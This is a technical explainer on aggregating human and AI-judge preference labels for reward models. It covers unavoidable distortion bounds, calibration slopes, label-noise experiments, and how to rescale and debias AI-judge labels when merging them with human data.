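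Suppose λ = 5 and a fifth of users assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response. The remaining users assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. The minority picks a 99% of the time. The majority has only a weak preference, so it still picks a 38% of the time. Overall, a wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The average utility of a is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of each other response. But if each user supplies one anonymous label, the data can't distinguish a from the others. The developer has to guess, and with many responses the guess will almost always be wrong.

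This construction gives the distortion that no method can avoid:

(λ / 2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

For RLHF with no limit on how far the language model may drift, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this value.

| λ | How often a user picks a response that is better by 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
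| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25 |

The loss grows as users become more consistent because noise carries information about the strength of a preference. A user who picks a response 60% of the time has a weak preference for it. A perfectly consistent user picks the better response every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the choices don't reveal how much that user cares. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) also point this out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Noise is useful for measuring preference strength only if everyone has the same λ.

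For large λ, the true worst case for RLHF without a drift limit lies between about λ and λ²/4. With a drift limit, it can grow exponentially in λ, because the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones and the limit can restrict the language model to responses that raters seldom compared with each other. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses no scores. It trains the language model so that no permitted alternative would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method keeps distortion to the unavoidable minimum, with or without a drift limit.

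These are worst cases, and populations built to defeat a method may be rare. Brodkey and colleagues tested a more ordinary case using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. Nash learning has the best guarantee for the whole population, but in the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 1.28 times the utility that Nash learning did, on average. Their own method, which serves different mixes to different known groups, reduced the figure to 1.08.

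### Keeping more than one number

A developer can also record both the vote share and the strength, which are 95% and 0.09 for the bullet points and 60% and 2.6 for the warning. The developer can then use strength to decide which prompts deserve the most attention, and vote share to decide where the system should be cautious.

A developer who knows how strong people's preferences are can also deliberately choose a more restrained rule than averaging. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of the utilities, called Nash welfare, favors the first response, 4 to 3. A rule like this requires a second kind of data, such as graded ratings, because choices supply only the vote share.

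Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model give each response a distribution of scores. In their 2023 experiment, half of the training labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness, and the model's input did not identify which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging each response by the lowest 1% of its score distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without that rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. The rule would favor the warning over the dangerous dose as long as the bottom of the distribution reflects how strongly people object, but training on choices alone can't guarantee that.

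*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward with a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of weight on functions that score the first response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. On the painkiller question, functions with 60% of the weight would score the warning higher. The developer then trains one language model on each function. An ensemble can also reproduce circular win rates, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* showed no single set of scores can fit.

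One function per annotator would meet the criterion, but a small random sample of annotators comes close, for the same reason that polls work. If a developer could copy the preferences of k annotators drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error is therefore 10 percentage points or less. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's full preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also NP-hard, even for one prompt with every vote share known, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The practical method trains the functions one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

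On four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions matched held-out vote shares better than the best possible single function that picks one response in each pair. This baseline is weak because it in effect predicts 0% or 100% for every pair. An ordinary reward model would have been a stronger baseline because it predicts probabilities in between.

The ensemble ignores how strong each preference is. A function that scores the dangerous dose far below the warning counts the same as one that scores it slightly below. The ensemble also can't identify the real groups behind the votes, and it doesn't guarantee the right answer to questions about larger sets of responses, such as how many people would rank a given response first out of five.

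One proposed way to use the ensemble is to pick a language model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. On the painkiller question, this method could recommend the dangerous dose up to 40% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* accepts that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. It also proves that a developer can drop functions that disagree unusually often with the population with only a limited loss of calibration, though someone still has to decide how much disagreement justifies dropping one.

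### Comparing strengths between people

The average of 2.6 for the warning assumes that one person's 5 units represent a stronger preference than another person's 1. We can't tell from their choices who cares more, because choices depend only on the product of λ and the utility difference. Asking them for ratings doesn't settle it either, because they may use the rating scale differently.

Some trade-offs don't require comparing preferences across people. A single rater can judge that the dangerous dose matters more than the layout of a packing list, using only their own scale. Whitfill and Slocum apply this approach fully by treating the developer's own preference as the target. Raters are then used to measure that preference, so there is no need to weigh people against each other. This doesn't help a developer who wants to serve a divided public.

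For averaging over raters, Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common scale. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, then divided each labeler's answers by that labeler's standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth if rich labelers name larger sums throughout, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labelers care overall. Gölz and colleagues make raters comparable by assuming that they all share the same λ, so two people who choose equally reliably count as caring equally, and a rater who chooses less reliably because of tiredness counts as caring less.

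Measuring agreement also involves comparing people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across raters, where each rater's percentile is the share of responses that the rater likes less. Moving from the 40th percentile to the 60th therefore counts the same for every rater, even if one rater avoids an ugly layout and another avoids an overdose. Anyone who rejects comparisons of preference strength as arbitrary has to explain why equal steps in rank should be worth the same to different people.

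A rough idea of how people's utility scales compare is often enough. On the painkiller question, average utility favors the warning unless one unit for the dissenters is worth more than 7.5 units for everyone else. A developer who doubts that scales differ that much can act on the average without knowing the exact ratio. In a case where a factor of 1.5 would reverse the result, the estimated strengths can't decide the question, and the vote share is safer to report.

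## Testing whether a model's gaps track label consistency

A developer can test what a reward model's gaps represent, but usually needs more than the single choices used to train it. The full test also requires repeated choices and separate ratings of how much better one response is than the other, all on the same pairs.

### Collecting the labels

The sample should cover every domain and rater pool, since an overall average can hide opposite errors in two domains. At least two people should label each pair, and one of them should label it again later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a good way to handle repeats in a study where annotators rated how similar two responses were. Annotators saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reversed order, so someone who always favored the left-hand response would look inconsistent. The study also included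 pairs of identical responses to catch people who weren't reading. Annotators were stable on the repeats but agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When raters are that stable and still disagree, more careful labeling won't remove much of the disagreement.

It takes many repeated answers to tell whether the disagreement on a single comparison is lasting. Under the guarantee given by Saravanan and colleagues, being right 95% of the time takes about 15,000 answers if the true value lies 0.1 from the cutoff. Estimating the average lasting disagreement over a domain takes far fewer. Suppose two people label each of 500 pairs, and one of them labels it again. If the two people disagree on 35% of pairs and the repeaters contradict themselves on 25%, the difference of 10 points measures lasting disagreement, with a standard error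 of about 3 points.

The test needs to include pairs that people label inconsistently, because the gaps should be smallest there. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on pairs marked "much better", because its participants were less consistent on "slightly better" choices. Leaving out the less consistent pairs gives a cleaner accuracy figure, but the remaining sample can't show whether the gaps are smallest on the pairs left out.

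### A slope for each domain

The next step is to fit a calibration slope β in each domain:

P(rater picks a) = σ(β · gap).

The test fits a logistic regression that predicts held-out labels from the reward model's gaps. One label per pair is enough because the fit averages over pairs. At a slope of 1, raters pick the higher-scoring response as often as the model predicts. At a slope of 0.5, a gap of 2 behaves like a gap of 1, so raters pick that response 73% of the time, while the model predicts 88%.

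With 400 labels, the 95% margin of error on the slope is about 0.17 in a domain where gaps are around 1.5 and about 0.4 in one where gaps are around 0.5, so domains with small gaps need more labels.

A model trained on majority votes will usually have a slope below 1 when the developer tests it on individual labels. In the earlier calculation, a majority of three turned a gap of 0.3 into 0.45, which gives a slope of about 0.67 even if training went perfectly.

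A slope of 1 in every domain shows that the gaps encode label probability, but it is not evidence that they encode preference strength. For both the factual question and the poems, raters pick the better response exactly as often as the gaps predict, so both slopes are 1. Yet one unit of utility adds 2 points to the gap on the factual question and only 0.4 on the poems, because a well-calibrated model's gaps include the full effect of consistency. A developer who concluded from the slopes that the gaps were comparable would be off by a factor of five.

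### Regressing gaps on agreement and strength

To find out which of the two a gap follows, the developer can fit

gap = b₁ · agreement + b₂ · strength.

Agreement is the log-odds of the vote share, and strength is the average rating of how much better one response is than the other. The ratings should come from different people than the votes, so that one person's mood doesn't affect both. The equation has no constant term because swapping the two responses flips the signs of the gap, agreement and strength.

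If gaps encode label probability, b₁ will be near 1 and b₂ near 0. If they encode strength, the gaps will depend mainly on the b₂ term. The regression can distinguish these cases only if agreement and strength aren't closely correlated in the sample. In many samples they are, because people tend to agree when one response is much better. The developer therefore needs plenty of pairs where raters nearly all agree but the difference is trivial, as with the bullet points, and plenty where raters disagree but the difference is serious, as with the painkiller warning.

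Vote shares are also noisy when each pair has few votes. If 75% of all raters would pick a response, four raters will still be unanimous about a third of the time. This noise pulls b₁ toward zero and can cause some of agreement's effect to be attributed to strength, so twenty votes on each of 100 pairs are more useful here than four votes on each of 500. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite when a vote is unanimous.

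Some developers will prefer to sort pairs by disagreement and compare the groups. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this with several measures, including Gini impurity (the chance that two labels drawn at random differ) and the share of annotator pairs who gave different labels. Its conclusions held for all of them. The second measure is safer when there are few raters, because Gini impurity computed from a handful of votes tends to underestimate disagreement.

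Comparing domains gives the most direct evidence about consistency. For each domain, the developer divides the model's gap by the rated strength, then checks whether this ratio is higher where raters repeat their own choices more reliably. In the example above, the ratio would be 2 for factual questions and 0.4 for poems, in line with the raters' λ. The comparison assumes that "much better" means the same amount on a poem as on a factual question, which the developer has to establish separately.

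### Two datasets with divided raters

*Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025) ran part of this test. It compared reward-model gaps between pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they split, but it had no repeats and no separate strength ratings.

It used MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored every response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two responses' scores served as the preference. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so the researchers used the full set of annotations.

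A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers built a taxonomy of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

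| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request, read in different ways | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

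Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Even errors in a response can produce real differences of judgment, since one rater may miss a mistake or think it matters less. The coding is somewhat subjective. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was 0.59 and 0.58 (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers coded the pairs by reading them, without repeat labels, so some of the disagreement they attribute to taste could be inconsistency.

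They then trained two versions of a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One learned from the majority label on each pair, and the other learned from every annotator's label as a separate example, which has the same effect as a soft label. The table gives the average win probability of the chosen response on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. "Chosen" means the response that the model scored higher, so no figure can fall below 0.5.

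| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Raters diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

If gaps shrink where labels agree less, diverging pairs should have much smaller gaps than agreed pairs, at least in models trained on all labels. Training on all labels lowered the gaps everywhere, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also found with soft labels, but the gaps for diverging and agreed pairs differed by only 0.006 on MultiPref and 0.040 on HelpSteer2. With around 200 diverging pairs in the MultiPref test set, differences of up to about 0.03 could be chance, but the larger HelpSteer2 difference is probably real.

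The all-labels figure for contested MultiPref pairs, an average win probability of 0.663, is reasonable because four votes that split 3–1 or 2–2 suggest a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The model's average for agreed pairs, 0.669, is surprisingly low because the votes on those pairs suggest a probability much closer to 1.

The model gave clearly smaller gaps to pairs that most raters considered equal, so it was not shrinking every gap alike. Its gaps reflected whether two responses were about equally good, but hardly reflected whether people would disagree about which was better.

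AI judges behaved similarly. A language model prompted to compare responses picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged, 73.1% of those on which they agreed, and 42.6% of ties.

### Why contested pairs kept their gaps

Majority labels are part of the explanation, because they remove the disagreement between raters, which widens the gap. But they can't explain the gaps in models trained on all labels.

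Four votes may also be too few to sort the pairs by true agreement. Suppose every pair in a dataset has a true vote share of 75%. About a third of the pairs will get unanimous votes by chance, and a perfect reward model will give the same gap to the unanimous pairs and the split ones. Now suppose half the pairs have a true share of 95% and the other half 60%. A perfect model's predicted preference probability would then average 0.89 on the unanimous pairs and 0.66 on the split ones. The MultiPref result looks much more like the first case. Compression could be fully present in MultiPref but undetected because true agreement varies too little between pairs.

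The evidence suggests that contested pairs can be predicted from the text to some extent, which counts against another possibility, that agreement varies but the model can't predict where. *Diverging Preferences* trained other models from the same base to predict both the average rating and the spread of ratings. Given one pair on which raters strongly diverged and one on which they did not, the best of these models picked out the contested pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Picking the pair with the smaller gap in an ordinary reward model did slightly worse than a coin toss, at 43.8% and 48.9% with all labels. The best model's scores are modest, but noise in the votes limits any predictor. In the example with true shares of 95% and 60%, even someone who knew every true share would distinguish split from unanimous pairs only 83% of the time.

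Later work is consistent with this. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) outputs a distribution of scores, which had several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 examples where raters disagreed. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement about offensive language, but their models often underestimated how opposed people were on the most polarizing items. Of the six general text features tested in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), only length was significantly related to disagreement between human coders.

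Length could also explain why pairs that raters disagree on have gaps as wide as pairs they agree on. If most raters favor longer answers, a reward model will learn to reward length. It will then assign a wide gap to any pair whose answers differ greatly in length, even though raters often disagree on such pairs.

To help decide between these explanations, a second panel could label the same pairs. If pairs that split the first panel are hardly more likely than others to split the second, the first panel's votes were too noisy to sort pairs into contested and agreed. If the splits recur, the developer can compare the model's gaps on training pairs with its gaps on held-out pairs. A model whose gaps separate contested from agreed pairs only in the training data has failed to predict which new pairs will be contested.

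The third experiment shuffles the soft labels. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 100,000 preference pairs with soft labels. One model used the original labels, one used the same labels randomly reassigned among pairs, and one used a single average label for every pair in a group. Relative to a model trained on hard labels, the average gap was 0.896 with the original labels, 0.818 with shuffled labels and 0.829 with averaged labels. Accuracy was nearly the same throughout. The original labels also gave wider gaps than shuffled ones under all five training objectives they tried. So a network can learn which pairs deserve wide gaps, and when the labels are shuffled it falls back to roughly the average.

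Lin and colleagues derived their soft labels partly from a model that had read the responses, so the labels were predictable from the text by construction. Real votes may not be predictable in this way, which could be tested by repeating the shuffle with MultiPref's votes. If a network trained on the original votes separated contested from agreed pairs no better than one trained on shuffled votes, it would have learned only the average level of agreement.

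### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can also lower label consistency themselves and measure how the gaps change. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped a random share of the labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These figures make the models look more robust than they are, since a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by guessing. The win probabilities moved toward 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps shrink toward zero.

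Win probabilities approached 0.5 sooner for models trained on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness) and on votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard than for models trained on UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which flipping labels brings win probabilities closer to 0.5 for pairs that start with small gaps.

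But the speed of the collapse is a poor measure of consistency on its own, because gaps can start small for reasons other than noisy labels. The same paper found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, so its utility differences may be smaller. The comparison also used prompts from RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and some datasets may transfer to it less well than others.

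Calibration error can mislead as well. For UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Shen and colleagues recommend including each pair in both orders in the test, but a model that always predicts 50% then has no calibration error. A developer who ranked datasets by calibration error could therefore prefer the one with the worst labels.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF with finer measurements. With DeBERTa, a small text-reading model, the average gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 32.6%. In an ideal fit, small gaps halve at 25% and large ones sooner. The Gemma figure is above that limit, so the model or its training must also have affected the gaps. The correlation between scores and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped,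 so a model can still produce gaps that follow a pattern when its training labels carry no information.

### Raters whose judgment drifts

Random flips don't favor either response, but a shift in the raters' own state may. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that people who label under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If 20% of labels come from raters in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick such a response, the pooled win rate rises by 3 points, which creates a gap of 0.12 on an otherwise even pair. This gap is small, but it favors the same kind of response on every similar prompt, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove it.

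This proposal has no results yet. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and whether strain affects preference labels is unknown. The paper makes five predictions. The first is that the preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires rater records that only companies hold. The other four concern the style of trained models. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it would not test whether raters' states caused any differences.

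The proposal identifies a bias that a calibration slope would miss. If the held-out labels come from the same strained raters, they share the training labels' bias, and the slope can still be 1. A developer should therefore collect repeat labels under different conditions, such as at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a run of distressing prompts. If the developer knows which rater gave each label, they can also look for drift within a session and for several raters changing at the same time. The hypothesis loses support if the labels stay stable after the developer accounts for topic, model version and changes in instructions.

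Shared working conditions also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, and their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. A margin of error of 0.17 on a slope, calculated for independent raters, would be too narrow for such a pool.

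### When identities and repeats are missing

With only one anonymous label per pair, a developer can fit a slope for each domain and dataset, and can check whether gaps mainly follow length. If the labels have timestamps, a sudden change in what raters prefer, or a gradual one on sensitive topics only, would suggest that the raters, their instructions or their working conditions changed. If some pairs appear twice by accident, the developer can also use them to estimate a rough conflict rate. Because the labels are anonymous, the developer can't tell whether a conflict comes from one rater's inconsistency or from disagreement between raters.

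A new panel can supply some of the missing data. Suppose ten new raters label a few hundred old pairs, and nearly all of them choose the same response on some of those pairs. If the original labels match that choice only 75% of the time, the original raters were either much less careful or wanted something different. The developer can read the mismatched pairs to help tell which. Obvious mistakes suggest carelessness, while a consistent preference for, say, shorter answers suggests different tastes. The new panel's strength ratings also make the regression possible, but it then uses the new panel's level of agreement, which may differ from that of the raters whose labels trained the model.

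## Merging human-labeled and AI-labeled datasets

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating and labeling a comparison of helpful answers with open models costs about one cent, against $1.30 for one from a crowdworker. At those prices, a developer who spends 90% of a budget on people still gets about 14 AI-labeled comparisons for every human-labeled one. A merged dataset will therefore contain mostly AI labels, except in domains where the developer chose to pay for people. If human and AI labels differ in consistency, that alone will make reward gaps differ between domains.

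A judge's consistency depends partly on its sampling temperature T, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Suppose a judge answers with a single letter, A or B, and its internal scores for the two letters differ by z. Then

P(judge picks A) = σ(z / T),

so 1/T acts like λ. With z = 0.5, the judge picks A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.2 and always at 0. (A judge that reasons in writing before it answers doesn't follow the formula exactly, but its verdicts usually vary less at low temperatures too.) People comparing the same two responses might split 60 to 40.

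Suppose an AI judge labels all the code in a dataset and people label all the ethics questions. One piece of code is slightly tidier than another, and one ethics answer is clearly better than another.

| | Utility difference | λ | Share choosing the better response | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, judge | 0.5 | 8 | 98% | 4 |
| Ethics, people | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| Code, if people had labeled it | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |

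In the merged dataset, the code pair's gap is four times the ethics pair's, although its utility difference is a quarter as large. If people had labeled both pairs, the code pair's gap would have been half the ethics pair's. The gaps would then be in the right order, but their ratio still wouldn't match the ratio of the utility differences, because people's λ differs between the two domains.

When the judge's temperature is 0, λ is infinite, but shared features usually keep the reward model's gaps finite. The gaps then depend on how well the reward model can predict the judge's verdicts from the text. A judge that nearly always picks the longer response will produce wide gaps. A judge whose verdicts depend on details the reward model misses will produce narrow ones, even though it never contradicts itself.

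### Self-consistency, agreement between judges and agreement with people

A judge can repeat its own verdicts reliably and still disagree with other judges or with people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often judges agreed with themselves and with each other by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. A single run matched the same judge's majority verdict 86% of the time on average, and about 95% at temperature 0. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%. Yagubyan quotes agreement rates of 66% and 81% from earlier work as human baselines.

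These percentages aren't directly comparable. The 86% measures how often one run agrees with the majority of 50 runs, while the human figures measure agreement between different people. Based on the published flip rates, two runs of the same judge would agree about 80% of the time. The 76% comes from so few pairs that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 88%, a range that includes both human figures.

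The study is more informative about how small differences in quality become near-certain labels. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored each response separately, the two scores differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on the median question, the judges repeated their majority choice 96% and 94% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3.

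The study does not show that judges are especially consistent on code. One judge departed from its majority verdict in 39% of runs on coding questions and 0% on ethics questions, while the other did so in 22% and 27%. These differences could be due to chance, since the study used only three coding questions and two ethics questions, but a developer still has to measure consistency in each domain.

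At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes such splits to small computational differences between runs, but the order of the responses may also explain some of the variation. The main experiment shuffled the order, and if the temperature-0 test did too, a judge that always picked the first response would also split evenly. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

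Banerjee and colleagues measured all three properties, though with different judges. The model that labeled their training data voted 32 times on each pair, with the order shuffled. They used a second model to judge the finished systems and compared its verdicts with those of two people and a third model.

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling judge, single vote against its own majority | 92% | 88% |
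| One person against the other | 80% | 60% |
| Evaluation judge against each person | 72% and 76% | 78% and 66% |
| Evaluation judge against another judge | 84% | 66% |

The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who labeled 50 comparisons per task, so their figures have margins of error of more than 10 points. On summarization, the evaluation judge agreed with each rater at least as often as the two raters agreed with each other. Still, the labeling judge's high self-consistency does not show whether people would have chosen the same responses.

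*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an extreme example of consistent scores that disagree with human ratings. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses three times each on a 100-point scale. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, but their scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the mismatch. These were weak judges scoring answers from GPT-2, a very small model, and stronger judges may do much better.

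The two judges also scored responses 23 and 10 points too high on average, but an equal error on every response cancels out in a gap. The low correlations are more serious because they mean the judges often ranked responses differently from people.

A judge can also be inconsistent across different forms of the same question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of a traveler's or tenant's preferences. They asked what that person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Someone who would pay $300 for one flight and $240 for another, both listed at the same price, should be indifferent if the second becomes $60 cheaper. The models' answers to the two questions showed large mismatches, which averaging over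 repeated runs doesn't remove.

Ford and colleagues studied flights, apartments and hotels, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to judging responses. Yagubyan's judges do show a similar pattern, giving responses nearly equal scores but choosing decisively between them. A developer who merges score-based labels with pairwise verdicts should therefore check the two formats separately, even when the same judge produced both.

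### Adding noise to imitate people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that AI judges can be too consistent to stand in for people. It aimed to simulate human labels cheaply so that researchers could test training methods without hiring raters. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But a held-out label from that prompt differed from the majority of three other labels from the same prompt only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

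Over-optimization occurs when a language model's reward keeps rising while the independently judged quality of its answers falls. It appeared when the labels came from people but not when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher relying on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that it was safe to optimize much longer.

To reproduce the human result, Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models, with varied prompts and examples. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random. This raised disagreement with the majority to 43%, above the human level, and over-optimization appeared.

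They also tested the two changes separately, training reward models on labels from the single prompt and from the pool, each with and without flips. Each reward model then picked the best of n responses. The win rate kept rising with n for both label sources without flips, but with flips it eventually fell for both, most strongly for the pool. Random error was therefore the main cause of the decline, and variety among the annotators added to the decline. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused over-optimization.

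With unlimited labels, random label flips would shrink the reward gaps without changing the order of the responses. The experiment used about 10,000 comparisons, few enough for the errors to make the reward model rank responses incorrectly.

More realistic noise didn't make the labels better for training. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on the single prompt's labels to a reference model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool, 55% for human labels, and 44% for the model before this training. So a developer who merges judge labels with human ones shouldn't add random errors to the judge's labels just to match the human noise level. Rescaling the judge's labels preserves their information.

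Those results come from 2023 models, and later work shows that performance can decline even when AI labels are consistent. Banerjee and colleagues took the majority of 32 votes for every label, yet Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell when they used the most synthetic data. They suggest that extra examples from one small generator and one judge add little new information.

### What published noise rates measure

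A developer choosing datasets to merge may look for estimates of how noisy each one is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report these:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

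Pan and colleagues got these numbers by running Cleanlab on the data, without relabeling it. Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags those that look wrong. "Noise" is the share of labels flagged, so it includes any label the classifier can't predict, whether the rater made a mistake or held a minority opinion.

The two highest figures may also reflect how the researchers set up the data. Their method scores single responses. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings that the researchers could split into high and low, but HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a person chose. Their sample count for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they probably treated each response as a separate example, marked chosen or rejected.

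Whether a rater chose a response depends on the response it was compared with, and a classifier given only one response lacks that information. Suppose every label is correct and rivals are drawn at random. A response that is better than 70% of its possible rivals wins 70% of the time, so the best guess is that it won, and this guess is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over responses of all qualities, even the best possible single-response classifier would disagree with 25% of these correct labels.

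The table therefore doesn't show that nearly half of SHP's labels are errors. The estimates can also be too low, because if a judge always prefers longer answers, a classifier can learn that rule and will flag almost none of the judge's labels. A developer who merged HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback and deleted the flagged examples would remove human labels at more than six times the rate of AI labels, and would probably lose many of the contested prompts for which human labels are most useful.

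### Measuring scale and bias on a shared set

A better way to compare the two sources is to have people and the judge label the same pairs. As with the calibration slopes, the developer needs a few hundred human labels in every domain, including those it plans to leave mostly to the judge, and more where gaps are small.

The judge may differ from people in scale, because it is more consistent, and in direction, because it favors something that people don't. The developer can estimate both by fitting

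P(person picks a) = σ(β · j + γ · length difference),

where j is the gap from a reward model trained only on the judge's labels. Using j avoids the infinite log-odds of a judge that never varies. The coefficient β measures the difference in scale, and γ corrects for a bias about length. The developer can add terms for other suspected biases, such as a preference for lists or for responses from the judge's own model family.

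Suppose the judge is four times as consistent as people and gives longer responses a bonus equal to half a unit on the human scale. In the table, positive numbers favor the response people prefer.

| | Human gap | Judge's gap | Judge's gap ÷ 4 | After also removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Better response is shorter | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
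| Slightly better response is shorter | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Dividing by four fixes the scale but leaves the length bonus in every gap. In the last row, the judge scores the wrong response higher, and no positive multiplier can reverse that. A smaller multiplier shrinks the correct preferences along with the error. Running the judge more often doesn't remove the length bonus either.

After fitting β and γ, the developer can use the fitted probability as a soft label for pairs that only the judge has labeled. In the code example, β is 0.125, so a verdict that the judge would repeat 98% of the time becomes a soft label of 0.62.

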